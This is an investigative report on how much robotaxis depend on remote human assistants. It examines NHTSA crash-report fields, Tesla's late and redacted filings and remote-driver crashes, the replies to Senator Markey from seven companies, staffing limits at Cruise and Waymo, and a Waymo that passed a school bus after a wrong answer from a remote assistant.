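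| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

The time allowed for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has confirmed the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties are a good reason to trust a crash report more than a press release, but the company still writes its own report, and NHTSA doesn't routinely verify it. NHTSA rejected calls for independent verification in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because it would slow down the reports. The agency instead compares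 them with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints.

The 2025 amendment makes the reports harder to compare over time. It added the $1,000 threshold, so a company no longer has to report a light bump from another driver to its stopped robotaxi. A company's crash total could therefore fall in mid-2025 even if its vehicles crashed just as often. The amendment also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had nothing to report. A company with no entries for a month may now have had no reportable crashes, or it may have failed to report them.

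After receiving fourteen comments, NHTSA considered further changes in spring 2026 but left the order as it was. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for more.

### Who was driving, according to the form

Three fields on the report form matter most to an autonomy claim: the type of operator, whether automation was engaged, and the narrative.

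NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the operator field, although the definitions date from the previous version of the order. The company can list the operator as a consumer, a person in the vehicle, a remote person, both an in-vehicle and a remote person, or nobody. A remote operator is someone outside the car who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". SAE International and California carefully distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, but this field combines them. A "Remote" entry is therefore evidence that someone outside the car had a role, but it doesn't show whether that person was steering or offering advice.

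"None" is ambiguous too. It means that nobody was responsible for any part of the driving task. Under SAE's definitions, a remote assistant doesn't perform the driving task, so a company could reasonably enter "None" for a car whose remote staff had just told it to proceed. Another company could enter "Remote" for an identical event, because that option's definition mentions assistance.

In the engagement field, automation counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Even a failed attempt to switch it on counts. NHTSA uses this rule because control may be passing between the human and the system in those seconds, and the driver may be confused about which of them has it. The rule also stops a company from leaving out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last second. This is sensible for finding defects, but it means a car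 can be reported as "engaged" when a human was steering it at the moment of impact.

The length of the period before impact changes which crashes count. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter in which Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla's own safety statistics for its customers' cars. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the feature was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. If a driver took control 12 seconds before a serious crash, Tesla would have to report it to NHTSA as a crash with automation engaged but could leave it out of its published statistics.

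A system can be recorded as "engaged" in a crash even when it was doing nothing difficult. EVwire describes two robotaxi crashes that Tesla reported for June 2026, both with automation verified as engaged. In one, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light when an SUV hit it. In the other, a robotaxi was parked in an alley when a neighbouring car reversed into it.

A report filed under "automated driving system" doesn't prove that the car had reached Level 4. The category includes Level 3 systems and prototypes, with or without a safety driver aboard, and NHTSA says it would have to ask for the specific level in a follow-up investigation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also acknowledges that some companies misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others did the reverse.

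The best remaining source for finding out who was driving is the narrative, the free-text account of what happened. In a study of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, NHTSA (2026) had analysts read the narratives alongside the other data. For each crash, they noted whether there was a safety driver and whether the automation was still engaged at the time of the crash, not just at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

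The narrative is also one of three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The other two are the version of the automation and whether the car was within its operational design domain. The order directs companies to keep such requests narrow, and a request doesn't guarantee confidentiality. But NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel rules on the request, so a request alone can keep a narrative from the public for a long time.

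### Tesla's late reports

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. By mid-February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The reports' usefulness depended on whether Tesla filed them on time and what it let the public read.

By October 2025, NHTSA already doubted the timing of Tesla's reports and had opened an audit query, a check on whether a company is meeting its reporting duties. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. It asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, what had caused the delay, and whether any crashes were still unreported. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which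 NHTSA had read about in a newspaper.

Many of NHTSA's questions concern Tesla's data and communication systems. The agency asked for a history of outages in the data systems and details of a possible fault in the modules that cars use to communicate with the company. It also asked what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges something that the car's data doesn't support. These details matter because a company that relies on data sent by its cars to learn of crashes may miss those that destroy the transmitter.

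The late reports in the audit query most likely concern customers' cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis, because the query's list of suspect reports starts at number 11020 and Tesla's first robotaxi crash is number 11375. The query is therefore evidence of weaknesses in Tesla's reporting process, not evidence that Tesla concealed robotaxi crashes.

Even reports filed on time take a while to reach the public. One of Tesla's January 2026 crashes has a report number about 400 higher than the others, which suggests that Tesla filed that report in a later batch. The mid-February total of 14 doesn't seem to include this crash. It was one of the crashes in which a remote employee was driving.

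### Seventeen hidden narratives

For most of the robotaxi service's first year, the public couldn't read Tesla's accounts of its crashes because the company marked every narrative as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the narratives were published, because competitors could use them to judge its progress.

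That argument may have been sincere, but it is awkward coming from a company that makes public claims about the same progress. With the narratives hidden, a reader could see that a Tesla with automation engaged had hit a fixed object at 8 mph, but not that a remote operator had been driving it.

In May 2026 Tesla refiled all 17 of its earlier crash reports with the narratives visible. Alvarez (2026) sorts them by cause in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. In eight, another road user hit or backed into the robotaxi, often while it was stopped at a light or stop sign. In seven, the robotaxi touched something while driving itself, including a kerb, a metal chain, a trailer hitch and a dog. In the other two, a remote driver was in control.

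The release helped Tesla on the question of fault, as Electrek, a frequent critic of the redactions, conceded. It helped less on the question of autonomy, because a safety monitor was aboard in all 17 crashes and two narratives described a human role that did not appear elsewhere on the form.

In their June 2026 letter, the senators still complained that Tesla regularly redacts the details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the May release, because Tesla reports crashes of customers' cars using Full Self-Driving separately, as Level 2. The senators also asked why NHTSA allows the redactions, when the agency says on its website that its chief counsel decides whether such information stays confidential.

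### Crashes with a remote driver in control

In the first of these crashes, in July 2025, a robotaxi had stopped at the side of an Austin street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor asked for support. A remote driver took control, sped up, turned left, drove up the curb and "made contact with a metal fence", in Tesla's words, quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla recorded a minor injury. In January 2026, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. A remote driver took control of the stopped car and drove it straight into a construction barricade.

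A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, where a robotaxi couldn't get out of a dead-end street. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) found that Tesla's report of this crash was the first in which it had listed a remote operator.

| | July 2025, Austin | January 2026, Austin | May 2026, Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the car needed help | It would not move forward | Trouble with navigation | Stuck in a dead-end street |
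| What it hit | Metal fence | Construction barricade | Tree stump |
| Speed | 8 mph | 9 mph | 2 mph |
| Operator field | Not marked as remote | Not marked as remote | Remote |

All three speeds are below Tesla's stated 10 mph cap on remote driving. The crashes were minor, but each is evidence of a trip on which the car did not do all the driving.

The two Austin reports show how a truthful entry in the operator field can still mislead. Both reports listed an operator in the car, which was true because each car had a safety monitor aboard. But both crashes also involved a remote operator, and NHTSA's definitions include an option for that combination. Anyone who filtered NHTSA's data for remote operators before July 2026 would have found no Tesla crashes.

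Electrek reads the "Remote" entry in the Houston report as Tesla telling the government that a person elsewhere was driving. The entry alone can't support that, because the same option covers remote assistance. Tesla's narrative refers to a "remote assistance operator", not a "driver", and says the operator "continued to recover the vehicle" and then hit a hidden stump. On any ordinary reading, a person who recovers a vehicle from a grassy slope and hits a stump is driving it. If so, Tesla used "remote assistance", the industry's term for giving a vehicle advice, to describe remote driving.

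By autumn, two commentators who follow NHTSA's data had counted five such crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, added two new filings to the earlier three. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter that is openly critical of Tesla, reached the same total in November. Both used the same federal files, so their agreement helps check the count but not the underlying facts. The first three crashes are well documented, but the last two rest on the commentators' reading of the narratives.

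Motorhead adds that two of the five reports don't mark a remote operator, which matches the two Austin crashes, and that Tesla listed automation as "verified engaged" in all five. Those entries may be correct even though a human was steering. Under NHTSA's definition, "engaged" is the right answer if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was driving at the end. Tesla may also consider the system to be on while a remote driver uses it to move the car. The entry doesn't show which explanation applies, so it is weak evidence either that Tesla misreported anything or that the system was driving.

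Motorhead says the five crashes do not disprove Tesla's claim to have a Level 4 system, and SAE International's standard supports that view. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote driver took over. The standard lets a person drive a Level 4 car away once the car has brought itself to a safe stop, so these cars may have done all the standard requires. The crashes do contradict the simpler claim that nobody drives these cars.

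### From a crash to a rate

Crash reports can show that a human role exists, as they did for Tesla's remote drivers, but not how often people perform it. If a remote driver frees a stuck car without hitting anything, NHTSA's files contain no record of it.

Lambert's article has the headline finding that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. This is because the data comes from crash reports, which leave out takeovers that didn't end in a crash. The finding would be the same for a fleet whose remote drivers had safely freed ten thousand cars and scraped five.

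The crash reports are equally consistent with rare and frequent remote takeovers. Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless mileage at nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, and three of the five crashes happened after Tesla began removing its safety monitors that January. If all three involved driverless cars, the number of takeovers depends on how often one ends in a reportable crash. A rate of one in 50 would mean about 150 takeovers, or one every 13,000 miles, which would suggest a car that seldom needs a driver. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 3,000 takeovers, or one every 670 miles, which would suggest a car that needs a driver every few days.

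The reports from other companies have the same limit, though their larger numbers help a little. Motorhead found more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, and none describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. If those companies regularly drove their cars remotely, one would expect at least a few such crashes by now, so the result supports their claims to avoid remote driving. It has little bearing on remote assistance, which companies can leave out of the narrative if they don't consider it relevant.

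Interventions by safety monitors are just as hard to count. If a monitor stops a robotaxi in time to prevent a crash, there is no crash to report. When Tesla's Austin fleet had covered about 250,000 miles, TechSpot noted that the company had not released figures on how often its monitors intervened. A low crash total from a supervised fleet could therefore mean that the system drives well or that monitors intervene often.

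A crash rate can't be calculated from the reports alone, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) used Tesla's 14 reports and an estimate of 800,000 miles to calculate a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles. The mileage estimate was extrapolated from a figure for "paid miles". If that means miles with a paying passenger aboard, it leaves out the miles the cars drove empty, and at least nine of the 17 crashes in the May release happened with no passenger in the car. The true crash rate would then be lower than Fortune's figure, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate how much lower.

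Commenters asked NHTSA to collect total mileage, and in May 2026 the agency declined. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects and not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. Leaving out mileage is reasonable for finding defects, since an investigator who sees a worrying crash can demand the mileage later, but that doesn't help a member of the public who wants to check a company's claim. The agency also declined to require reports of near-misses, citing the burden on industry.

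Senators Markey and Blumenthal want companies to report much more. Their letter asks NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size, road types and the methods behind public safety claims, as well as reports of unplanned stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles. The reports of unplanned stops would reveal some cases where a car needed rescuing. But the senators don't ask how often remote staff advise or drive the cars, so a company could still withhold that number even if NHTSA adopted every request.

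## What companies say about remote help when asked

In February 2026, four months before that letter to NHTSA, Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and none of them told him. Their replies are still the most detailed public account of what those staff do, and Waymo's includes a staffing figure that sets an upper limit on how often its vehicles could be getting help.

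*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which all work on passenger vehicles, also sent letters. Markey's office published all seven letters in one file.

### How a request works

When a Waymo car approaches roadworks where oddly placed cones could be closing either of two lanes, it can ask a remote assistant which lane is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives a similar example. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that a car may ask about an ambiguous situation even if it could confidently continue alone.

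Waymo sends the question to an available assistant it has certified for that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is clean.

The assistant can influence the car's path in several ways, some more direct than others. The least direct is to report that a lane is closed and leave the car to plan its response. The assistant can also request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a whole path for it to evaluate.

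After asking for remote help, the car keeps driving or waiting and continues to work on the problem itself. Waymo says that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car has usually solved the problem before it arrives. If the advice arrives in time, the car checks it against its sensor data and can follow it, delay following it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

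The assistant then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. If the car has stopped and advice can't get it moving, a roadside crew comes to drive it away. A separate team of senior assistants deals with collisions, police and towing.

Other companies' cars request help slightly differently. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a description of the situation and its own plan to an assistant, who approves or replaces the plan. At May Mobility, assistants suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". In a similar example from Waymo, an assistant guided a car to use a private driveway, where Waymo's cars don't normally go, to let a truck pass.

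In those last two cases, the human assistant gives the car permission to do something it would not ordinarily do by itself, which is more than supplying a missing fact. The car still steers and brakes, but a claim that it "makes all its own decisions" would be hard to defend.

### Fourteen questions to seven companies

Markey sent his letter on 3 February 2026, the day before the hearing at which Peña testified. Eleven of its 14 questions were about how remote assistance works, including how often vehicles request it, how often the human's input changes the vehicle's plan, where the staff are and how long signals take to reach them. The other three were about crashes involving remote help, staff training and internal policies. Markey's staff then sent follow-up questions.

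The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), is an advocate's document. Senator Edward J. Markey published it on the day he asked NHTSA to investigate the industry, and he was already working on a bill to regulate remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The report calls Waymo's use of overseas staff a "risky practice" before giving any evidence of harm. But its main findings match the companies' letters, which anyone can check.

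| Company | What remote staff may do | Reply on how often they help | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | It "varies" | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Confidential | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No rate given | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Details withheld as sensitive | 200 ms |
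| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive | Question skipped | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest lanes or paths | Trade secret | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No answer | 333 ms at worst |

Some of the delay figures come from later correspondence with Markey's staff and don't appear in the letters, so readers have to trust the staff's account of those figures.

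No company said it didn't know its rate of remote help requests. Waymo wrote that it keeps figures by city and time of day, which it needs to plan staffing. It also wrote that improvements to its system have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no figure for any year. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside Waymo can check it.

Motional came closest to giving a number. It reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. Motional presents this as progress, and it may well be, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. Suppose 90 of 100 interactions in some period of 2022 were about obstacles. The total for an equally long period in 2026 would be about 11 if the other kinds stayed at ten, or 1,500 if the obstacle cases stayed at 90, though the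 second is unlikely.

### Who may drive remotely

Tesla was the only company to say that its remote staff may drive its cars. It wrote that they can take direct control as "the final escalation maneuver" after everything else has failed. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew. In the same letter, Tesla called its Austin service "fully autonomous".

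This admission is consistent with the crash reports in which Tesla's remote staff were controlling the car, and it makes Tesla's silence about how often they do this more important.

Waymo wrote that it has no remote drivers and that nobody on its staff can start driving a car remotely. It then describes a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder. With it, a specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. This is at least close to remote driving, because a human seems to decide when the car moves and which way its wheels point. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. If so, it may still be accurate to say that people don't drive Waymo's cars remotely, but it would be too strong to say that they cannot.

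Tesla's staff have a comparable command, a short "nudge" forwards or backwards, which Tesla lists separately from direct control. An auditor who asks only about "remote driving" could therefore miss a second way staff move the cars.

### Can the car refuse bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His staff doubt this, citing a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

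There is a general reason to share their doubt. The power to refuse protects best against advice that conflicts with something the car has already detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But when the car requests help because it can't determine which lane the cones close, it has little to check the answer against, so the power to refuse offers the least protection in the cases where the human is really needed.

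If the car has no grounds for rejecting a human's answer, the human has in practice made the decision, even though the car may well be able to reject it and the companies say the system "remains in control".

### Delay and distance

Markey's staff devote much of their report to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 feet in that time.

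Delay matters less to someone answering a question than to someone driving remotely. The staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Messages take 100 milliseconds longer each way with Waymo's overseas centres than with its American ones, which adds about a fifth of a second to an exchange in which the assistant already needs seconds to look at the scene and reply. The scene may well change while the assistant is thinking, whether the assistant is overseas or in Michigan.

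Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in two cities in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Their location and licences raise fair questions about training and accountability, but have no bearing on how much the car does without human help.

The delay figures give some support to Waymo's denial of remote driving. A round-trip delay of half a second would make it hard for anyone in the Philippines to steer a car through city traffic. They could still advise the car at every junction, and the delay figures would not reveal that.

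### Cruise's figures from 2023

One robotaxi company has published figures for remote help, though only under pressure. In November 2023, shortly after General Motors' Cruise stopped its driverless service, the New York Times reported that Cruise had employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. The Times cited two people familiar with the operation, according to a passage reproduced on Nexa (2023), an Italian mailing list.

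Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded in a comment on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the cars were "being remotely assisted" 2 to 4 percent of the time on average in complex urban environments, Gizmodo reported. Cruise then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. According to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, Cruise also said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that these assistants did not steer.

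Cruise largely confirmed how often its cars used remote help but disputed what the figure meant. The Times wrote that workers frequently had to intervene to control a car remotely. Vogt replied that the figure counted sessions the cars had started, often before it was clear they needed help. Many ended before a human looked at anything, and many others were quick requests for confirmation, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023). Vogt didn't say how many sessions remained without those two kinds, a number he needed to support his argument.

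The two staffing figures probably count different people, which would explain why they seem to conflict. A company needs about four full-time employees to staff one desk around the clock, so one assistant on duty per 15 to 20 cars means roughly a quarter of an employee per car. The rest of the 1.5 employees per car would be other operations staff. The person who posted the Times passage on the mailing list nevertheless summarised it as constant remote checks, with three workers for every two cars.

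Cruise's own figures are at least consistent with each other. If 15 cars each need help 2 percent of the time, they occupy one assistant for 30 percent of a shift. If 20 cars each need help 4 percent of the time, they occupy the assistant for 80 percent. If the cars average 10 mph and need a session every four to five miles, each session would last between about half a minute and a little over a minute.

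Cruise could honestly say that its cars drove without remote assistance at least 96 percent of the time, even though critics could correctly point out that the cars sent requests for help every few miles.

### What Waymo's staffing can show

Waymo has not published figures like Cruise's, but its staffing limits how much help its cars can be getting. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that on 17 February 2026 about 70 remote assistants, including the senior team, were "on duty worldwide at any given time" for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take about 294 people, each working 40 hours a week.

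An upper limit follows if each assistant deals with one car at a time and is busy every second:

- 70 assistants for 3,000 cars means that at most 2.3 percent of the fleet's time has an assistant's attention.
- That is 84 seconds per car per hour. If a request takes 30 seconds, each car can make at most 2.8 requests an hour that a human answers.

The 70 is the number of people on duty at once, not total headcount. Seventy employees on 40-hour weeks would put only about 17 people on duty at once, so misreading the figure as headcount makes the cars look about four times as independent.

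| | 70 on duty at once, as Waymo wrote | 70 employees in total, a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants working at any moment | 70 | 17 |
| Fleet time with an assistant's attention | At most 2.3% | At most 0.6% |
| Answered requests per car per hour | At most 2.8 | At most 0.7 |
| Miles per answered request | At least 2.8 | At least 12 |
| Answered requests per ride | At most 3.5 | At most 0.8 |

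The last two rows use Waymo's weekly totals of about four million miles and 400,000 rides. They are more reliable than the two rows above them, which are calculated as if all 3,000 cars were always on the road. Some cars are always charging, being cleaned or waiting in a depot. If only half are out at a time, the limits for each working car double, to 4.7 percent and 5.6 requests an hour, but the limit per mile stays the same.

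These are upper limits, and the true rate is almost certainly lower. Waymo has to staff for busy periods, so its assistants must be idle some of the time, and the senior team also handles crashes and tow trucks. Nobody outside Waymo knows what share of their time assistants spend on requests or how long a request takes. If they spend 40 percent of their time on requests that take 30 seconds each, the cars get an answer about once every seven miles. If each request takes a minute, the cars get one about every 14 miles.

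If the staffing figure is accurate, Waymo has 43 cars for every assistant, so it can't have a hidden person watching each car continuously and ready to take over, as a safety driver would.

Waymo's staffing figure can't show that its cars request help less often than Cruise's did. Waymo's remote assistants could answer up to one request every 2.8 miles, which is enough to cover the rate Cruise reported in 2023. The figure also leaves out the roadside crews who retrieve stuck cars.

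Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the figure of 70 as an important clue to how often the cars ask for help, which is about right. Markey's report doesn't mention the figure, which is strange given that its first finding is that companies hide how much help their cars get, though the figure does make Waymo look better than the report does.

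Understanding AI writes that 70 people "oversee" Waymo's fleet, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also describes them as overseeing the cars. But Waymo says they don't monitor the cars and only answer requests.

### Is advice a kind of driving?

The companies' main defence is that advice isn't driving. The newsletter Changing Lanes supports them by comparing remote help to air traffic control, in which people on the ground help guide aircraft but don't fly them. Ryan McNamara, the former naval aviator who signed Waymo's letter, rejects Markey's comparison to airline dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. But Aurora compares its assistants to the dispatchers who support human truck drivers.

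Koopman thinks the companies are dodging the question. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he criticized Peña's testimony the day after the hearing. He points out that the car can be "in charge" of the driving task while a human performs some of it. Peña had called the remote assistant's information just one more input to the car. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving.

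His best example is a remote assistant who tells a car what colour a traffic light is. The human identifies the object, as with the empty bag on the road, but here the answer may send the car through a junction with cross traffic.

Koopman also suggests that a Waymo might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. This is less convincing because, by Waymo's account, its assistants don't supervise the car as a Level 2 driver must. But Level 4 doesn't describe the traffic light case well either, if the car would have had no basis for crossing without the human's answer.

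Koopman complained that Waymo had never denied in writing that its assistants were drivers. Twelve days later, Waymo told Markey in writing that it doesn't use remote drivers and that its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Waymo clearly denied that anyone operates the cars remotely, but it didn't answer Koopman's question. He had already accepted that the assistants weren't steering, and was asking whether someone who supplies perception the car needs is doing part of the driving.

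### Safe without help, or able to keep going?

Markey's staff use "autonomy" in roughly its ordinary sense. They argue that cars that often need remote guidance rely heavily on people, even when nobody is steering them, and that this undermines the companies' claims.

The companies mostly answer a different objection by stressing that their vehicles stay safe if no human responds. An Aurora truck that gets no reply would, for example, pull off the freeway. A Zoox robotaxi can pull over by itself, and a Motional car that loses its connection during a request for help stops itself. If this works as described, the vehicles don't need remote staff to avoid a crash.

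A company can truthfully claim that its cars are safe without remote help even if customers would be stranded without it. Zoox wrote that it monitors how busy its remote assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if there are too few assistants to support them. This is a sensible precaution and unusually direct evidence that the size of the service depends on human labour.

### What a published rate would settle

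Two of these disagreements are about what "driving" and "autonomous" mean. Companies and critics could agree on every fact about the traffic light and still disagree about whether the remote assistant was driving. They could also agree that a car gets help once every ten miles and disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

Other disagreements are about facts, and knowing how often cars get remote help would settle them. It would show whether help is rare or routine, whether Waymo's requests per mile really are falling, and whether one company's cars need people more than another's. But a rate doesn't measure the quality of the advice. Koopman regards the combined safety of the car and the remote assistant as the real issue, and a car that rarely gets help could still be less safe than one that often does, if the advice it gets is bad.

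One reason companies give for keeping their rate of remote help secret is that it would mislead people. May Mobility points out that companies don't count sessions in a standard way. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding its system, since the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. Cruise's experience supports this concern. Its figure included sessions that no human ever looked at, but headlines still described its cars as relying on human assistance every four to five miles.

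This is a good argument against publishing one raw number, but it doesn't justify withholding several numbers with definitions. Markey had asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, a measure that leaves out the requests Waymo calls immaterial. A company could report how many requests its cars made per thousand miles, how many a person answered, and how many answers changed what the car did.

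Waymo's other stated reason for withholding the figures is that they are trade secrets whose release would give rivals "deep insights" into its engineering progress. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the number of requests doesn't matter for understanding the system's performance. If rivals could learn that much from the figures, the figures are presumably good evidence about autonomy too, though perhaps an expert competitor could interpret a number that would only confuse the public.

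California came close to requiring some disclosure. An early draft of State Senator Dave Cortese's bill would have made companies report monthly how often manual control was necessary, or how often remote or field staff exercised control. The state would have published the totals, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). These reports still might not have produced a useful rate, because a company that doesn't count advice as control could have reported zero for its remote assistants.

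The draft also required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 cars, all in service, would have needed 1,000 people on duty, whereas Waymo had 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants, although their tasks are vastly different.

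The governor signed a much milder version on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), omits both the staffing ratio and the monthly count. Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly records of how they respond to crashes, stuck cars and emergencies, but not of how often assistants answer queries from cars. The DMV will publish summaries for each company.

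California law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in the state, but neither requirement applies to remote assistants. Waymo can therefore keep its remote staff in the Philippines as long as California accepts that they are not driving.

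## Investigations of failures: what happens when human help is wrong, slow or missing

When remote staff answer a robotaxi's requests correctly and promptly, an onlooker cannot tell whether the car needed the help. This can become visible when the answer is wrong or late, or when the car never requests help. Such a failure is a crude, unplanned version of a test that an auditor could run by deliberately withdrawing help, because investigators can see whether the car's behaviour changes when the human contribution does.

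One well-documented failure can show that a car depends on people for some part of its work, and how, but not how common that dependence is. The failures that come to light also aren't a representative sample. For example, some school buses carry cameras that film any car passing an extended stop arm, but few other traffic rules are monitored this way.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some of them had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo said it had already updated every car by 17 November. In February 2026, Waymo and the other six companies that Markey questioned told him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff.

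On the morning of 12 January, between those two assurances, an empty Waymo passed a school bus that was loading students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

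A school bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and the car behind it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

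The human role is unusually clear in this case because investigators have the exact question and the one-word answer. The car had stopped by itself, so it had detected a reason to stop, and it set off again only after a person wrongly told it that this was not a bus with active signals. The car very probably set off because of that answer, although NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report.

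That is hard to reconcile with the assurance about dangerous advice, which Waymo gave Markey about five weeks after the incident. The law makes drivers wait for a loading bus because a child may appear too late for anyone to brake, so advice to pass one is dangerous even when the road is clear. A defender of Waymo could reply that the assurance concerns collisions. Waymo had pointed out in its recall filing that the sensors its cars use to avoid pedestrians kept working as the cars drove past stopped buses, so the car might well have braked for a child whatever the assistant had said, though not necessarily in time.

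The assurance therefore did not protect against a wrong answer to a query the car had sent. That answer came from Michigan, which also weakens the idea that overseas staff are the main risk.

Investigators have not yet explained why the assistant said "No", or how confident the car was in its own reading of the scene. They also haven't said whether the car would have stayed put if nobody had replied, which matters most to an autonomy claim. The human help caused the violation if the car would otherwise have waited until the stop arms folded, but only failed to prevent it if the car would have driven on before then.

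In the earlier violations, the car itself seems to have been at fault. Waymo explained them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. It said that a software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were in its way and drove on to clear its path. Waymo listed 12 citations and no collisions, and did not mention remote staff.

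A software error and a human error thus produced the same violation, and footage from a camera on the bus would have looked the same in both cases. Only the record of questions and answers, which Waymo holds, can show which error occurred.

That record would be useful now that NHTSA is investigating whether the recall worked. The agency opened its inquiry on 9 November 2026, and most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations, and NTSB is investigating another from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The software fix may have been inadequate, or assistants may have kept giving wrong answers, but nobody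 has published how many of the incidents involved an assistant.

The federal crash order doesn't require a report when an automated vehicle passes a stopped school bus without a collision. NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry in October 2025 because of a single media report from Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

### Slow answers in a blackout

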